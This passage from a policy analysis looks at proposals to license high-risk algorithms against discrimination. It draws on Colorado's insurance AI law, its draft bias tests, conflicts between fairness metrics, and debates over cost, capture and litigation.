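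### A presumption that high-risk systems are unlawful

Starting from European law, Malgieri and Pasquale propose that high-risk AI, roughly the uses on the AI Act's list, should be unlawful until its provider shows that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. A public authority would judge the provider's written justification, and the public could read at least a summary. The authority could require audits and renewals, and applicants' fees could help pay for its work. Malgieri and Pasquale regard fines after the event as too weak, because a company can treat a small fine as a cost of doing business.

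On discrimination, the provider would have to prove that its system treats people without bias and doesn't exploit those in a weak position. It would also have to show that it used only necessary data. An employer doesn't need to know applicants' religion, ethnic origin or plans for children to choose the best candidate, and a company that collects such facts may be hiding deliberate discrimination. But limiting data can also make bias harder to detect, because an authority can't compare results by ethnic origin unless someone records or estimates it.

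Malgieri and Pasquale suggest licensing credit-scoring systems whose makers show an authorised testing body that they do not process data on forbidden grounds. That test alone would be too easy to pass, since a model can infer race from other data. Their broader fairness requirement could catch such a model, but they set no impact ratio or other measure for deciding whether a model meets it, and they leave the grounds for refusing a licence to later work. Until those grounds are set, neither the authority nor a developer whose system has an impact ratio of 0.75 can tell whether the system would get a licence.

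### Colorado's law on insurers

An insurer needs a licence to do business in Colorado, and the state can attach duties to that licence without approving each model. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) did this for insurers' use of "external consumer data", meaning information such as credit scores, shopping habits, education and court records that insurers add to their traditional methods. The law covers algorithms that use such data in marketing, pricing, claims and other insurance practices.

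The Act prohibits unfair discrimination by race, sex, disability and several other traits, but not age. Discrimination is unfair if the data or model correlates with a protected trait and produces a disproportionately negative outcome for the group that exceeds "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and costs. Suppose a score makes one ethnic group pay 12% more than another for car insurance, although the group's claims cost only 7% more. The higher claims can account for seven points of the gap, but the insurer would have trouble justifying the other five. The Act doesn't say how large an unexplained gap has to be. According to Malgieri and Pasquale, California, Hawaii and Massachusetts ban credit scores from car insurance, which avoids this calculation for those scores.

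Governor Jared Polis signed this insurance law three years before he objected that Colorado's general AI law regulated results regardless of intent. The insurance law does that too, and it stayed in force when the state repealed the general law.

The commissioner of insurance can examine an insurer's algorithms without waiting for a complaint. The Act also requires the commissioner to write rules for each type of insurance and to consider whether those rules would threaten insurers' solvency. The rules must give insurers a reasonable time to remedy an unfair impact, and must let them use data and models that the state's Division of Insurance has already assessed and found fair. This last provision is the closest the law comes to licensing an algorithm, though an insurer doesn't have to seek such a finding before using a model.

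### Governance comes first

The rule now in force is the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025). It has applied to life insurers since November 2023 and to car and health insurers since October 2025. The Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body, notes that the regulation's definition of external data includes telematics, the records of driving behaviour that some car insurers use to set prices.

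The board, or a board committee, must oversee the insurer's use of external data. The insurer must keep an inventory of every data source and model, including each version, and document important changes. It must monitor how its models perform and give people who complain enough information to act on a bad decision. The insurer remains responsible for any model it buys from a supplier, and the Division can demand the supplier's documents through the insurer. When a health insurer uses a model to help decide whether to authorise treatment, a healthcare provider must take final responsibility for any refusal.

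Each year the insurer files a report of at most ten pages, signed by an officer who attests that the company complies. An insurer that can't attest to this must submit a plan to correct the problem. An insurer that wants to start using external data must report first, but it doesn't have to wait for the Division's permission.

An insurer that breaks the rule can face a civil penalty, an order to stop, or the suspension or loss of its licence. Revoking a large insurer's licence could leave its customers looking for new cover, so a fine or an order to stop using one model is the more believable threat. The Division still has an advantage over the agency that enforces New York City's audit law. It knows which companies it supervises, and those that use no external data have to say so in writing, so an insurer can't leave outsiders guessing by publishing nothing.

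### The draft test and its trigger

The governance rule requires insurers to remedy racial discrimination that they detect through tests set by the Division. The Division published draft tests for life insurers in September 2023. Under the draft, insurers would estimate each applicant's race from first name, surname and location, much as Meta does for housing ads, because the Act doesn't require insurers to ask applicants their race.

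Locke Lord's *Colorado Exposes Draft Life Insurance AI Data Testing Regulations for Unfair Discrimination* (2023) sets out the main steps of the draft test. Insurers would have compared approval rates for Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with the rate for white applicants. If a difference was statistically significant and at least five percentage points, the insurer would have had to test further. Insurers would also have compared prices, and tested further if a group's price differed significantly from that of white customers and was at least 5% above the average for all policies. The further tests were meant to find which variables contributed to the gap. Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation On AI Testing For Life Insurers* (2023) explains that insurers would have reported the results every year.

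If an insurer approves 90% of white applicants and 84% of Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.93, far above the four-fifths threshold, but the six-point gap would still require the insurer to look for the cause. When most applicants are approved, this trigger is much stricter than the four-fifths rule. It is also more lenient for small insurers. With 1,000 applicants in each group, a six-point gap is clearly statistically significant. With 100 in each, chance would produce a gap that large about a fifth of the time, and the insurer would not have to investigate further. Under Tutt's standard, the same lack of evidence would be a reason to refuse permission.

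The Division had still not adopted a testing rule by October 22, 2025, more than four years after the legislature passed the Act. That day it reissued *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), which excuses life insurers from describing such tests in the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025. The Division expects later reports to describe them, but insurers will have no official test to run until it adopts a rule.

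| Part of Colorado's scheme | Position |
|---|---|
| Ban on unfair discrimination | In the 2021 Act |
| Governance rule for life insurers | In force since November 2023 |
| Governance rule for car and health insurers | In force since October 2025; first full reports due July 2026 |
| Numerical trigger for further testing | Only in the 2023 draft for life insurers; not adopted by October 2025 |
| Duty to remedy what the tests find | In the governance rule, but it needs an official test to take effect |

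After a failed test, the draft would have required the insurer to find the responsible variables, and the governance rule would require it to remedy any unfair discrimination and record the steps it took. The governance rule sets no deadline, although the Act required the commissioner to allow a reasonable period. Without an official test, the Division can check that an insurer has committees, inventories and procedures. Edelman found that judges accepted this kind of compliance as a sign of fairness.

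There could be no official test results until the Division adopted a test, and even then the public may see little of them. The Act makes the documents that insurers give the Division confidential, protects them from subpoena and bars their use as evidence in private lawsuits. The commissioner can publish combined or anonymous figures and use the documents in the state's own cases. Confidentiality may make insurers more candid, but the filings don't help a customer who suspects discrimination.

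### When fairness measures conflict

Colorado's trouble in settling on a test supports one of the main objections to licensing, that nobody agrees on what an applicant should have to prove. *Algorithmic fairness* (2025) examines the dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that among people in a Florida county who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Those figures were correct, but so were the figures of the software's maker, Northpointe, which replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups.

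A lending model can produce the same conflict. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans. In group A, 200 would default, and in group B, 400 would. The lender rejects everyone the model flags as too risky.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
| Flagged, and would default | 120 | 240 |
| Flagged, but would repay | 80 | 160 |
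| Share of flagged people who would default | 60% | 60% |
| Share of good borrowers wrongly flagged | 10% | 27% |
| Approval rate | 80% | 60% |

In both groups, 60% of the people the model flags would default, so its flags are equally reliable. It also catches 60% of the defaulters in each group. Yet a good borrower in group B is more than twice as likely to be rejected as one in group A, and the impact ratio is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

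Better programming alone can't make all these measures equal. If a flag is right 60% of the time, the model wrongly flags two good borrowers for every three defaulters it catches. Group B has twice as many defaulters to catch, so the model wrongly flags twice as many of its good borrowers, and the group has fewer good borrowers to begin with. The conflict disappears only if the groups default at the same rate or the model makes no mistakes.

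*Algorithmic fairness* found that the American bills it examined did not specify a definition of fairness, so a developer could pick a measure its system passes even if the system fails the one a critic picks. A licensing authority given no definition would have to choose one itself, case by case, and two states could choose incompatible standards.

The conflict is less severe if the law sets a tolerance instead of demanding equality. In the example, the lender would reach an impact ratio of 0.80 by approving 40 more people from group B. If it chose them at random from those the model had flagged, about 24 would default and 16 would repay, and a flag would still be right 60% of the time for both groups. A real lender couldn't lawfully choose people by race, so it would need a different model to reach that ratio. Still, the example shows that a law can require both a minimum impact ratio and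 equally reliable predictions. The lender would have to accept the additional defaults, and the gap in wrongful rejections would shrink only to 24% against 10%.

Legislatures can also choose different measures for different uses. US employment law already starts with selection rates. *Algorithmic fairness* points out that this would be a bad measure for a medical test, because if one group has more of a disease, equal rates of diagnosis would leave some of its members untreated. For diagnosis, a law could compare how often the system misses the disease in each group. These choices are political as well as technical, which is a reason for a legislature to make them openly rather than avoid them.

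### Too many tools would fail

Disparities are common enough that a simple pass mark would exclude many useful systems. If New York City had required every impact ratio to reach 0.8 for a licence, it would have refused more than half of the tools in the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, some of them because a single group had few people in it. *Algorithmic fairness* adds that a system has many results, so a critic who compares enough of them will find a difference somewhere. It also criticises the bills for forbidding "unjustified" disparities without giving companies a procedure for justifying them.

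A legislature can meet most of this objection by using the threshold to start an inquiry. Under Colorado's draft test, a five-point gap led to more testing rather than a ban, and the Act's definition allows a gap that losses explain. If a hiring tool fell below 0.8, a law could require its developer to show that the disparity reflects something the job needs and that the developer had searched for a less discriminatory model. The authority could ignore groups too small to give a meaningful figure.

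Colorado's comparison with losses can excuse too much, the same weakness that Barocas and Selbst saw in the business-necessity defence. If a shopping habit predicts claims well because it tracks race, the insurer can still justify using it by pointing to the claims. Requiring a search for alternatives helps, but it doesn't settle the most accuracy a developer can be required to give up, which Upstart and its monitor disagreed about. A licensing authority could set that limit before testing began and refuse a licence to a developer that ignored it, which neither a monitor nor a bias auditor can do.

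In the United States, such a threshold would also face a constitutional challenge. Refusing permission because of a racial disparity would put more direct pressure on companies than the lawsuits the Justice Department already objects to. A threshold that only requires a company to explain itself would be easier to defend.

### Costs, small firms and constant updates

Many critics object to requiring permission at all. Chilson and Thierer (2022), in *The Coming Onslaught of "Algorithmic Fairness" Regulations*, attack the "permission slip" approach, including an earlier version of Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal, for treating software as guilty until proven innocent. They cite a study for the European Commission which estimated that the quality-management system required by the draft AI Act would cost about $193,000 to $330,000 to set up and $71,400 a year to maintain. At the lower set-up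 figure, a developer with ten customers would have to recover about $26,000 from each in the first year, while one with 1,000 customers would have to recover about $264 from each. A fixed cost like this favours large firms, even if lawmakers don't intend it to.

Malgieri and Pasquale would phase licensing in, starting for example with systems that affect more than a million people. That would spare most start-ups, but Malgieri and Pasquale concede that a small company can do serious harm with, say, a program that scores students. Exempting small developers from a rule on hiring would leave job applicants unprotected when employers use those developers' software. It might be better for the licensing authority to supply standard test data and software, which would lower the fixed cost for all developers. Fees based on sales would also help.

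Chilson and Thierer also point out that developers release new versions weekly or even daily, and that waiting for approval would slow improvements "to the speed of government". This is a strong objection to reviewing every change. The objection is weaker if the licence lets the developer rerun an agreed test after each update and return to the authority only when the results get worse. Colorado's insurers have to record new versions and explain material changes, but they don't have to wait for approval.

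They also argue, correctly, that certifying a learning algorithm without its data would be meaningless. But this objection doesn't apply to most licensing proposals, under which an authority would test the model after it had learned from the data. The authority still couldn't predict the disparity in every employer's pool of applicants, so a licence would need to require monitoring once the tool was in use.

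### Regulators that change sides

An agency that works closely with an industry may come to serve it. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* warns that oversight on the FDA's model could turn into "check-box certification", distract from powers that agencies already have and give industry openings to capture the regulator. Charging applicants fees, as Malgieri and Pasquale suggest, would give the authority money to hire experts but might also make it reluctant to lose applicants.

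Tutt accepted the risk of capture, arguing that state legislatures are no safer and that without one strong agency, regulation would probably be incoherent. He also suggested that two agencies with overlapping duties would be harder to capture than one. The lack of a test in Colorado doesn't prove that insurers captured the Division. The Act required the Division to consult consumer representatives as well as insurers, and the technical questions are hard.

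A change of government may be the bigger danger. Tutt considered the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau the best current model for the new agency, calling it "remarkably nimble, powerful, scalable, and effective". In 2026 the same bureau removed the disparate-impact test from the credit rules. A licensing authority with new leaders could start approving everything just as quickly. Its licences might then do harm, because a company sued for discrimination would present its licence as proof of fairness. Writing the threshold into the statute would limit this danger, since only the legislature could remove it.

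### Leaving discrimination to the courts

*The Litigation Solution*, an article published by the International Center for Law & Economics, says courts should deal with biased AI by applying existing discrimination law to its results. It argues that regulators can't define bias in advance or remove it without sacrificing accuracy, privacy or innovation, and that rules about design protect established companies. Chilson and Thierer also think existing law is enough.

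Courts have the advantage of judging a particular decision with real consequences, so a judge hearing a case about a sales job doesn't need a definition of fairness that also works for cancer tests. Lawsuits can also change a system, as they did with Meta's housing ads and SafeRent's scores. But the argument for courts assumes that people can discover a disparity and afford to prove it, and Derek Mobley's lawyers are still arguing about the evidence after nearly four years. It also relies on disparate-impact law, which federal agencies have stopped enforcing and the Justice Department wants to narrow. Someone who prefers courts to licences has a strong reason to oppose both changes.

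A country can require licences and still allow lawsuits. Malgieri and Pasquale want both, because a company can promise good behaviour to get a licence and then break the promise. Tutt's proposal is less favourable to plaintiffs. He expected developers to welcome federal rules that displaced state liability, and he wanted the agency to make the final decision on safety. If his proposal covered discrimination, people like Mobley could lose their state-law claims once the agency approved the software.

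Licensing could make lawsuits easier because developers would already have measured the selection rates that plaintiffs need. A legislature could let plaintiffs obtain the test results after they sue, under a court order protecting trade secrets. Colorado's insurance law prevents this by making the documents insurers file inadmissible in private cases.
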